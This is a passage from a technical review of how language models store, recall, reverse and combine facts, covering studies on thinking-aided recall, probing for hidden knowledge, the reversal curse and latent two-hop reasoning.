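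The definitions are still reasonable for their purpose, because one success can be enough to show that a fact is in the weights, and a user would want the model to recall a fact regardless of the question's wording or direction. But "fails to recall a third of the facts" doesn't mean that GPT-5 gets a third of plain questions wrong.

Another worry is that the passage, typically about 100 words long, might help a model guess the fact. The researchers tried to choose only objects that a reader couldn't guess from the passage, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts from the same passages, so the passages evidently don't help a weak model much. A stronger model could guess more from the same clues. Researchers could measure this with passages about events after a model's training, since the model can't have stored those facts.

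Using Wikipedia also makes a high encoding rate more likely, because developers are likely to give it priority in training. The researchers deliberately looked for facts that models would probably have stored. They took them from the opening summaries of pages and discarded a fact if a web search found more than one answer to any of its questions. Even the rarest facts in WikiProfile come from a Wikipedia page. The encoding rate would probably be much lower for facts from local newspapers or specialist journals, and lower still for private people's birthdays. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to other sources.

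Their own checks mostly concern grading and sampling:

- When they required a grade above 0.99 instead of 0.5, the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts, and more than 10% of facts were still known only with thinking.
- A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers.
- With eight answers per question, the share of facts passing each question was stable to within about half a percentage point.
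- Reverse questions remained harder when the researchers included facts that the models hadn't encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

These checks make it unlikely that noise or a biased grader produced the results. They don't address the difference between passing at least one prompt and passing all of them.

### Thinking as an aid to recall

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5 to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between the two types of question from 9 points to 2.

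It isn't obvious why thinking should help with a question like where Oasis first played, which doesn't require a chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model retrieve the fact itself.

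More varied answers would increase the number of questions a model answers correctly at least once, but not the number it answers correctly almost every time. Both numbers rose in models trained to think. The three larger Gemma 3 models, which lack this training and wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to, answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer almost every time. Asking a model to reason may therefore be a poor substitute for training it to, although the Gemma models also differ from the others in size and training data.

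The recovery rate is much higher for encoded facts than for unencoded ones, which suggests retrieval more than inference. However, only about 40 facts were unencoded in Gemini 3 Pro, so its recovery rate for them is imprecise. Those facts are also likely to be the most obscure, and the model may have stored few related facts from which to infer them.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested more directly what thinking contributes. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model was apparently using the extra computation. The model runs each additional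 token through all its layers and can use the results when processing later tokens. On SimpleQA, however, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made performance worse.

The content of the thinking also matters. The researchers listed the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with thinking switched off. These lists helped more than meaningless text of similar length. For example, with thinking off, the model named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal, but it correctly named Birendra when the prompt listed the first nine kings. Thinking seems to help in much the same way as the Wikipedia passage in WikiProfile, except that the model has to write the cues itself.

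Thinking could also bring out answers that were very unlikely to appear otherwise. Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA, thinking nearly doubled this share in some comparisons. Thinking helped no more on questions marked as needing reasoning or several steps than on simple ones, though there were too few of the marked questions to rule out a difference.

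Developers have mostly trained models to think about mathematics and code, which may not teach them the best way to recall facts stored in their weights. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Ma and Hewitt gave trivia questions to four models that think by default, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction helped with trivia, though it is unnecessary for mathematics. They also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, could improve recall.

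Thinking can also introduce errors, because the model may invent the facts that serve as its cues. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check every fact in the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash and then compared final accuracy:

| Facts stated while thinking | SimpleQA, final answer right | EntityQuestions, final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

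Hard questions probably produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with a false fact still tended to do worse. The false fact may not have caused the wrong answer, though, because both could result from recall going badly from the start of the attempt. Keeping only attempts with correct facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 27.9% to 31.3%, but this depended on web search, and a system with web search could just look up the answer.

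In WikiProfile too, models could recall some facts without thinking but not with it. Calderon and colleagues also cite studies in which thinking increased hallucination.

### Answers that never appear

WikiProfile counts a fact as stored only if the model can produce it in some context. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether a model's activations can identify a right answer that the model never gives at all. They defined knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers:

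K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if K is clearly higher with an internal score than with any external one.

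Their internal score came from a linear probe, which they trained on other questions to classify answers as correct or incorrect. They tested three open models from 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product manufacturers, record labels and book authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing, as it was for 64% of questions.

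One question was which company produced the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. For Gemma-2-9B, the candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model had a 76% chance of generating "BMW" and a 1% chance of generating "Volvo", and "Volvo Buses" didn't appear in any of the 1,000 samples. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put the correct answer first in three of the eight pairs (K = 0.375). Asking the model whether each answer was true got five pairs right, and the probe got all eight right.

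The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question, by an average relative margin of 40%. The margin was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct.

Using the probe to choose among the samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because the probe can't choose an answer that the model never generates. With the missing correct answers added to the candidates, accuracy would have been 32.0%. Asking the model whether an answer was true also worked better than ranking answers by how likely the model was to generate them. Similarly, models in WikiProfile could recognise answers to reversed questions that they failed to produce.

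Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context might bring out such hidden facts. If so, the two studies describe the same failure in different ways. However, a model that completes a Wikipedia passage has at least produced the name, while a probe's ranking depends on what the probe learned to detect. In the 9% of cases where the model never gave a right answer, the correct answer came from a database and the incorrect ones came from the model. A probe might pick up on a difference in style between the two sources, which could arise if, for instance, the database used more formal names.

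*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives some reason for this concern. When models generated the answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The paper also describes a task without such clues, in which a model reads an ant's moves on a grid and judges a statement about where the ant ends up. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe found almost nothing. So activations can contain information that the output doesn't show, but in this case the information was the result of a calculation, not a stored fact.

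Probes may also detect how hard a question is. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe was at most 3 percentage points better than features of the question, such as its category, at predicting whether a model's answer would be right, and that difference was within the noise. This counts against treating a probe's success across different questions as evidence of hidden facts. It doesn't undermine the ranking results in *Inside-Out*, where all the candidates answer the same question, so its difficulty can't separate them.

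## Facts that can be recalled in only one direction

The leading models in WikiProfile answered reverse questions less reliably than direct ones, but outsiders can't check the order in which their training text stated the parts of each fact. Researchers can control this order by teaching a model facts they have invented. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Reversal Curse* with fictitious celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time".

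### The original experiments

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on single sentences about 90 invented people. For 30 of them, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. The last 30 were described in both orders, in separate sentences, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact was paraphrased 30 times in each order used. They then asked new questions in both directions about the first 60 people. The table shows how often the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer.

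| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly an effect of the grading, because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. Given a description, a model that had seen the name first in training scored zero, and it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. This held for all four sizes of GPT-3. Changing the training settings or increasing the dataset to 40,000 sentences didn't help.

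The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people. It correctly named 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. They then gave it each parent it had named correctly and asked for a child. It named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of these pairs. This is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and using only pairs for which it had already named the parent favours the child-to-parent direction. GPT-4 may also have withheld information about private individuals, although Llama-1 base models, which weren't trained to do so, showed the same pattern.

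### Reversing a fact in the prompt

The same GPT-3 models could reverse a fact almost perfectly when the prompt stated it. They could therefore infer "B is A" from "A is B", but fine-tuning them on "A is B" didn't enable them to recall "B is A".

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two ways of learning more systematically by either fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity sentences or putting the whole dataset in its prompt. They scored each question by comparing the probabilities of the correct name and three wrong ones, without showing the model these options. The model was nearly always right with the dataset in its prompt but almost never right after fine-tuning, even though random guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come at the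 end of training sentences, whatever the description. This bias explains why it did worse than chance, but Berglund's comparison of probabilities suggests that the link from description to name was also missing.

Fine-tuning did slightly better when the facts supported one another. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and described their relations in short articles. The fine-tuned model answered reversed questions somewhat better than chance. A model that reads "birds include eagles" and also "eagles have wings" can use the second fact as further evidence that eagles are birds. Putting the articles in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning.

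Researchers could close most of the gap by having a model write out reversals and other inferences from the training data, then fine-tuning on these as well. This makes a fact available in both directions, but only because the training text now includes the reversed sentence.

Another option is to let the model search for the answer. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes a model trained to think before answering. Given a description, it proposes a name, recalls the description that goes with that name, and stops if the two descriptions match. It did better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than a model with the facts in its prompt, because it can only check names it proposes. For the Boardwalk, the model would list Manchester bands and recall where each one debuted, so every lookup would run in the trained direction. Such a search may partly explain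 why thinking narrowed the gap between direct and reverse questions for GPT-5.

Forward lookups could also explain why models in WikiProfile did well on multiple-choice reverse questions. The options include the missing name, so a model can recall facts about each option in the forward direction, even if it has stored no reverse link.

### Why the reverse direction gets no training

The linear memory described earlier, W = vkᵀ, turns the key for Oasis (k) into the value for the Boardwalk (v). Getting from the Boardwalk back to Oasis would require the transpose, Wᵀ, because Wᵀv returns k (if v has length 1), but a model never applies Wᵀ while it answers a question. When a prompt mentions the Boardwalk, the layer receives a key for the Boardwalk and returns whatever it has stored under that key, which may be nothing about Oasis.

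Gradient descent doesn't fill this gap by itself. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, show why in a very small model, in which every entity is one token and a table Θ holds a score for each ordered pair of tokens. The probability that B follows A is

P(B given A) = exp(Θ_AB) / Σ_v exp(Θ_Av)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Training on "A is B" minimises the loss L = −log P(B given A). Its derivatives are

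∂L/∂Θ_AB = P(B given A) − 1

∂L/∂Θ_Av = P(v given A), for every other token v

∂L/∂Θ_BA = 0

The last derivative is zero because Θ_BA doesn't appear in the loss. Gradient descent therefore raises the score of B after A, lowers the scores of other tokens after A, and doesn't change any scores after B. With four tokens, all scores starting at zero and a step size of 1, a single step raises P(B given A) from 25% to 48% and leaves P(A given B) at 25%.

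Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. As training continues, the probability of the trained direction approaches 1, while the probability of the untrained direction never rises above 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size. This remains true even if the model sees many other pairs in both directions. They tested the result by training a 24-layer transformer on 200 pairs of tokens, 140 in both directions and 60 in only one. The model learned the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 60 missing reversals.

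In these small models each token has its own scores, so learning one pair gives the model no information about another. A real model shares its weights across facts, so an update for "A is B" could in principle also put information about A into the vector for B. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" because it depends only on predicting B from A, not on predicting A from B later. The derivation shows that training doesn't push the model towards the reverse fact, but it doesn't rule out that the model learns that fact in some other way.

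### Searching by attribute

Fine-tuning adds a few facts to a finished model, so the failure might not occur when a model learns its facts in pretraining. In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave six attributes, such as birth date, university and employer. They also trained the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

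The models could learn to give a person's attributes almost perfectly. But their accuracy was close to zero on what Allen-Zhu and Li call inverse search, which asks for the person with certain attributes, even when the question listed every attribute and asked only for a first name. Writing five versions of each biography with the sentences shuffled didn't help, and neither did larger models or 50 times as much data. Accuracy improved only when the researchers moved the name so that it first appeared after some of the attributes.

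Repeating the full name at the start of every sentence didn't help either, even though this put the name after several attributes. This is probably because the model could copy the name from the first sentence instead of predicting it from the attributes. To link B to A, training has to make the model predict A from B, and placing A somewhere after B doesn't guarantee this.

Allen-Zhu and Li found the same asymmetry in GPT-4, which gave the correct next sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the correct preceding sentence only 0.8% of the time. GPT-4 could find the verse before a given Bible verse by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number. This method requires no backward recall because Bible text often has numbers both before and after a verse.

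### Changing what the model has to predict

If a model learns a fact only in the direction it has to predict, the obvious remedy is to make it predict the other direction too. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text once as written and once backwards. "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" becomes "the Boardwalk at gig first their played Oasis", so the model has to predict the band from the venue. They compared reversing every word with keeping the words within each name in their normal order. The table shows accuracy on unseen reversals for invented names of different lengths.

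| Training text | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also reversed word by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Also reversed, with names intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Word-by-word reversal works badly for long names, probably because the model learns the name backwards and then has to put it back in order. Keeping names intact also worked on synthetic biographies, where the model recovered 99% of full names when given all six attributes but none when given only a birth date. In the reversed biographies the name came after all the attributes, so the model apparently associated it with the whole set instead of with each one.

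The gains were much smaller in ordinary pretraining. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with reversed text named the celebrity child of a given parent 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained with the same amount of computation but no reversed text. This was a hard test for the method because neither model could recall many of these facts in the forward direction.

Other researchers have changed the training objective instead of the text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in a passage. After training on facts that put the name first, GLM correctly answered about 80% of one set of reversed questions, while Llama got none right.

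Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked at what such training changes inside the model. In one method, they hid some words in a copy of each passage and put the full passage after it. A model predicting a hidden name in the full passage can then use words that normally come after the name. Gemma-3 4B trained this way reversed 45.0% of the celebrity facts tested, and BERT-Large, an older model that reads in both directions, reversed 86.4%. Both scores fell to zero when training never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for, so the models had to practise predicting that name.

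Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the MLP activations for a fact with those for its reversal. If the model had stored one fact that it could read in either direction, the two sets of activations should be more similar than those for unrelated facts, or a consistent shift should lead from one to the other. They found neither pattern in Gemma, where a linear probe couldn't tell whether a shift led from a fact to its reversal or to an unrelated fact. BERT organised facts more by subject, but the probe still confused reversals with other facts about the same subject. Both models therefore seem to have stored a fact and its reversal separately, although a linear probe can't rule out a more complicated connection.

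Diffusion language models, which learn to restore words hidden anywhere in a text, can have the same problem. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) contrasts them with ordinary models, which learn to predict each word using only the words to its left. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that reversal failures persist in diffusion models, and that a change to the weights that makes a model answer a question in one direction may not affect its answer to the reverse question.

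### Families and bilinear structure

If a model stores the two directions of a fact as separate entries, the entries can contradict each other, for instance when an editor changes only one. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* whether an ordinary next-word model could instead learn a structure that connects the two directions.

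The dataset described 1,000 invented families of ten people, linked by eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. A typical sentence was "Curtis Scott Wall son Jacob Scott Wall", meaning that Curtis's son is Jacob. The training text included all 36 facts about each of the first 500 families. For the other 500, it left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers in each family, and these 6,000 facts formed the test. To complete "Jacob Scott Wall father", a model had to reverse the sentence about Curtis.

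The researchers trained 27 transformers from scratch, each with 12 layers and 206 million parameters. They used nine levels of weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and three random starting points per level. Weight decay makes it harder to store each fact separately, because doing so takes large weights, which the decay keeps shrinking.

All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. With weight decay below 1, all of them did poorly on the missing facts. Above that, some models reached nearly perfect accuracy while others failed, and even the random starting point could decide the outcome. The researchers compared models that scored below 40% with models that scored above 98%. Each family has only three fathers and three mothers, so a model that had learned who belonged to the family and which members were parents could get about a third of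 the answers right by guessing.

To find out how the successful models represented relations, Kim and colleagues took the vectors for two names, s and o, from the same layer and fitted a matrix M_r for each relation r. The score

f_r(s, o) = sᵀ M_r o

should be close to 1 if o is the r of s, and close to 0 otherwise. This is a bilinear score, which means that it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. They fitted the matrices on 125 families and tested them on 125 others. In layers 6 to 9 of the successful models, accuracy peaked above 95%. A linear map from subject to object, like the one Hernandez and colleagues used, stayed near or below the 33% expected by chance, as did adding a fixed vector for each relation. In the failed models, none of the three methods worked well.

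A bilinear score can be read in both directions. A single number is equal to its own transpose, so

sᵀ M_r o = oᵀ M_rᵀ s

If M_r scores husbands, its transpose scores wives. Multiplying matrices chains relations together. Suppose c, m and f are perpendicular vectors of length 1 for a child, its mother and its father. Then M_mother = cmᵀ and M_husband = mfᵀ store one fact each, and

M_mother M_husband = c(mᵀm)fᵀ = cfᵀ = M_father

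because mᵀm = 1. (Kim and colleagues write the two factors in the opposite order.) In the successful models, both operations worked well in the same middle layers. The composition result is the more informative one. Once a matrix scores husbands accurately, its transpose has to give the same scores to the same couples in reverse, so success with wives follows almost automatically. A product of two fitted matrices doesn't have to match a third, and it will do so only if the model has arranged its vectors for people in a suitable way.

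The researchers then ran 50 editing tests on each model. In each test, they gave a woman a different husband by fine-tuning the output matrix of one MLP layer on a single sentence. A consistent model should then also give her as the new husband's wife, him as her children's father, and the children as his. Nearly every edit succeeded on the sentence itself in both kinds of model. In the successful models, the change usually spread to the related facts, and unrelated facts were more likely to stay intact than in the failed models. In the failed models, the change hardly spread at all, so their answers about the rest of the family still matched the old marriage.

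The bilinear score's fit to a model explained 94% of the variation in how far edits to that model spread. The models tended to either succeed or fail at reversal, so this figure may mostly reflect the difference between two groups. Some other property of the successful models could have caused both the better fit and the wider spread. Edits spread best when made in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the bilinear structure was clearest. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to act while the model is still building the structure.

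The training data also made reversal easier than in Berglund's test. All members of a family shared a middle and last name, so a question about Jacob limited the answer to ten people. Each family's facts also formed one document, which the model saw in 1,000 different orders. Jacob's name therefore often came before his father's, with other sentences in between, and the model had to predict "Curtis" with Jacob already in the context. Berglund's sentences provided no such practice. Finally, the other 500 families provided complete examples of how "son" and "father" relate.

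### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the training data, adding sentences that link a name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they can change which weights gradient descent finds.

Their proof concerns a one-layer transformer in which gradient descent favours a matrix with a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions). A simplified case with one couple shows the idea. Let the columns of a matrix stand for the inputs Alice and Bob, and the rows for the outputs Alice and Bob. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a 1 in the lower left corner, and x is the strength of the untrained link from Bob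 back to Alice:

| Training data | Top row | Bottom row | Square of the nuclear norm, for x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward fact only | 0, x | 1, 0 | (1 + x)² |
| Forward fact and identity sentences | 1, x | 1, 1 | 4 + (1 − x)² |

With the forward fact alone, the norm is smallest when x is 0, so the model doesn't learn the reverse link. Adding the identity sentences puts 1s on the diagonal, which makes the norm smallest when x is 1, so the model learns the reverse link too. The full proof also assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites, so the model already represents the two relations as inverses.

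Ma and colleagues tried the recipe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 100 randomly matched couples. After fine-tuning on the forward facts alone, the model answered 0% of the reversed questions correctly. Adding sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help, and the model often learned to answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy reached about 50% when they instead added the facts that "the wife of Alice's husband" is Alice, that Bob's name is Bob, and that the name of Alice's husband is Bob, with the last fact repeated six times. A similar recipe for parents and children worked about as well.

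Accuracy depended heavily on the format of the names and on weight decay. It was nearly 100% when each name was a single-token number, but 10% when names were three tokens long. It rose from 12% with a weight decay of 0.15 to 55% at 0.30, then fell to 33% at 0.45.

The training text never states that Bob's wife is Alice, but the working version comes close. If the model has learned that "Alice's husband" refers to Bob, a sentence about the wife of Alice's husband trains it to predict Alice from something like its internal vector for Bob. That would fit Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the model must be trained to predict the missing name. It would also explain why the plain version failed, since it trained the model to predict Alice only from her own name.

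### Training objective or learned representation

Many researchers attribute the reversal curse to next-word prediction, which trains a model to predict B from A but not A from B. Kim and colleagues attribute it to how a model represents what it has learned. In their experiment, the models that could reverse facts and those that couldn't had the same objective, architecture and data, which shows that next-word prediction doesn't always produce the curse. But the objective still explains why models don't reverse facts by default. Most successful remedies make the model predict the missing name from the other one, and those that Coda-Forno and colleagues examined seem to have made the model store the reversed fact separately instead of connecting the two directions.

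Models apparently learn a shared structure when it fits the data more efficiently than separate entries. In the families, eight relations constrain one another, and strong weight decay penalises storing each fact separately. The better-than-chance reversals in Lampinen's network of categories also suggest this. A band's first venue has far fewer connections of this kind. A model couldn't infer that Oasis started at the Boardwalk from everything else about the venue, so for such facts it probably still matters whether the training text gave the venue first.

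Experiments on synthetic data can't show how often this happens in large models. Kim and colleagues say they haven't checked whether models trained on ordinary text contain bilinear structure, and they expect different kinds of knowledge to have different structures. Real training text also repeats well-known facts in many wordings and in both orders, so a model that answers a reversed question correctly may have read the fact in that order rather than reversed it itself. To distinguish these cases, Berglund and colleagues suggested searching a public training set for facts that it states in only one order, then asking a model trained on it about them in the other.

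## Facts that cannot be combined

A model can recall two facts separately, each in the direction it learned them, and still fail to combine them. Suppose it correctly answers that Lena Hart is a citizen of Denmark and that Denmark's head of state is King Frederik X. Someone then asks, "Who is the head of state of the country Lena Hart is a citizen of?" This is a two-hop question because it requires looking up two facts, which are linked by Denmark, the bridge entity. If the model names another monarch, its three answers can't all be true, so it has made a factual error and is also logically inconsistent.

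### With and without written steps

Models combine facts much better when they write out the steps. Once a model has written "Lena Hart is a citizen of Denmark", "Denmark" is part of the text it reads, and it only has to answer an ordinary question about Denmark. Thinking can also help with single facts, but there it helps by supplying cues. To study how models combine facts without written steps, researchers make the model answer immediately, so that it has to work out the bridge entity in its activations, which they call latent reasoning.

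A model can answer a question correctly without combining the facts it involves. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because it has read that name near hers many times, or because it is a common answer. They therefore leave out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. Other researchers teach models invented facts, which no earlier document can contain.

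### The order of the layers

A transformer normally runs its layers once, in order, for each token it produces. To answer the question about Lena Hart immediately, it has to retrieve "Denmark" in one layer and use it in a later layer to retrieve "Frederik X". If the model stores the facts about Denmark only in layer 10 but doesn't retrieve "Denmark" until layer 20, it has already passed the layer it needs for the second lookup. Writing out the intermediate step avoids this problem because "Denmark" then becomes part of the input and passes through every layer.

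In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) measured the two hops separately in Llama 2 models. One of their 45,595 prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they used the logit lens to check whether the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, had a higher probability inside the model than when the prompt mentioned a different song. It did about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the second hop, they changed the activations to strengthen the name and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. This happened 60% of the time. Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

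In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined when each hop takes place. They gave six Llama and Pythia models prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To read an intermediate vector, they copied it into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what the vector stood for. They could recover the bridge entity (here, John Lennon) at the last token of the first entity (here, "Imagine") in 41 to 78% of cases, usually from early layers. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the last token of the prompt. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the bridge entity appeared at about layer 8 on average and the answer at about layer 17.

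Biran and colleagues then tested whether more layers would help the models answer questions they had gotten wrong despite knowing both single facts. They used a method called back-patching, in which they saved a vector from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer in the same token position, and let the model continue from there. The model could then process its intermediate result with layers it had already passed. For 32 to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, at least one back-patch produced the right answer.

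That range is an upper limit on what back-patching could achieve, because a question counted as recovered if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some recoveries may have happened by chance. The timing evidence is mixed, since the bridge entity appeared later, on average, in wrong answers than in right ones for four of the six models, but slightly earlier for the other two.

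### The two-hop curse

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts to rule out shortcuts. They named the failure they found "the two-hop curse". Each of their 693 sets linked three names with two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the single facts from every set, with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. To give the models practice in combining facts, they also trained them on the two-hop questions for 450 sets, answered both with and without written steps. They then tested the models on the other 243 sets.

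All four models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two open models gave the correct city no higher probability than a city taken from another test question.

If the wrong layer order were the only obstacle and models stored facts at random depths, about half of the pairs would happen to be in the right order, so the chance-level result already suggests another obstacle. Balesni and colleagues also tested the layer-order account directly by training Llama 3 to store the first facts in layers 0 to 12 and the second facts in layers 12 to 24. The model still couldn't combine them. Adding a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10 didn't help either. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

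The models did better under other conditions. Llama 3 could combine some facts if both had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one it had learned in pretraining. For example, the researchers taught it that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala and asked when that language was released. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but answered only about 20% of the two-hop questions. Shortcuts can't explain this result, so the model must have combined some facts, though far fewer than it could recall.

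The researchers suggest that the model represents the bridge entity in two different ways. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns a vector that makes it output "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. The linear memory described earlier shows why this matters. Let k₁ be the key for Russ, v the value that makes the model output "Hay", k₂ the key under which a later layer stores Hay's birthplace, and u the value for Showing. If k₁ has length 1, passing it through the two memories gives

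W₂W₁k₁ = (u k₂ᵀ)(v k₁ᵀ)k₁ = (k₂ · v)u

The answer is only as strong as the overlap between k₂ and v. If the two vectors for Hay are perpendicular, the result is zero, even though both facts are stored and the layers are in the right order. Multiplying the matrices for family relations worked because the same vector for the mother served as both key and value.

Training on the two facts separately also doesn't teach a model to connect them directly. Zhu and colleagues proved this for the kind of simplified model they used to study the reversal curse. After learning A → B and B → C separately, the model can't predict C directly from A, because training on A → B lowers the score of C after A and training on B → C doesn't change it.

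### Linking the bridge entity to itself

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested whether a model treats the bridge entity as the same thing when it is an output and an input. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on facts of the form a → b and b → c, where b is the bridge entity. They then took the vector from which the model produced b and substituted it for b in a prompt asking for c. On combinations outside the training data, the model never answered correctly.

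They then added training examples in which each bridge entity leads to itself (b → b), similar to the sentences Ma and colleagues used against the reversal curse. With only one type of first-hop relation, models trained this way correctly answered nearly all the two-hop questions, although they had never trained on one. When the researchers kept these examples for only some of the entities, accuracy closely matched the share of entities that had them.

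The explanation again depends on gradient descent favouring a matrix with a small nuclear norm. In the simplified case below, each row gives the scores that an input assigns to the outputs b and c, and x is the strength of the untrained link from a to c:

| Training data | Scores after a | Scores after b | Square of the nuclear norm, for x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → b and b → c | 1, x | 0, 1 | 4 + x² |
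| The same, plus b → b | 1, x | 1, 1 | 4 + (1 − x)² |

The extra example changes the value of x that minimizes the norm from 0 to 1, so the model links a directly to c. The relation in the question then determines whether the model outputs b or c.

This solution is a shortcut, because the model doesn't look up b on the way to c. It also works less well as the number of possible combinations grows. Accuracy fell steadily as Lin and colleagues increased the number of first-hop relations from one to nine, including in small models with Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma architectures. Lin and colleagues suggest that pretrained language models already have something like b → b, because they can copy and restate text, which may partly explain why they can combine some of their facts.

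Other research traces the difficulty to the second hop. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models could answer new two-hop questions when the second hop resembled those in training but always failed when it didn't. The lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers had learned mainly to output it, not to look up another fact about it. A recurrent style of training that let the model reuse the same circuitry improved accuracy.

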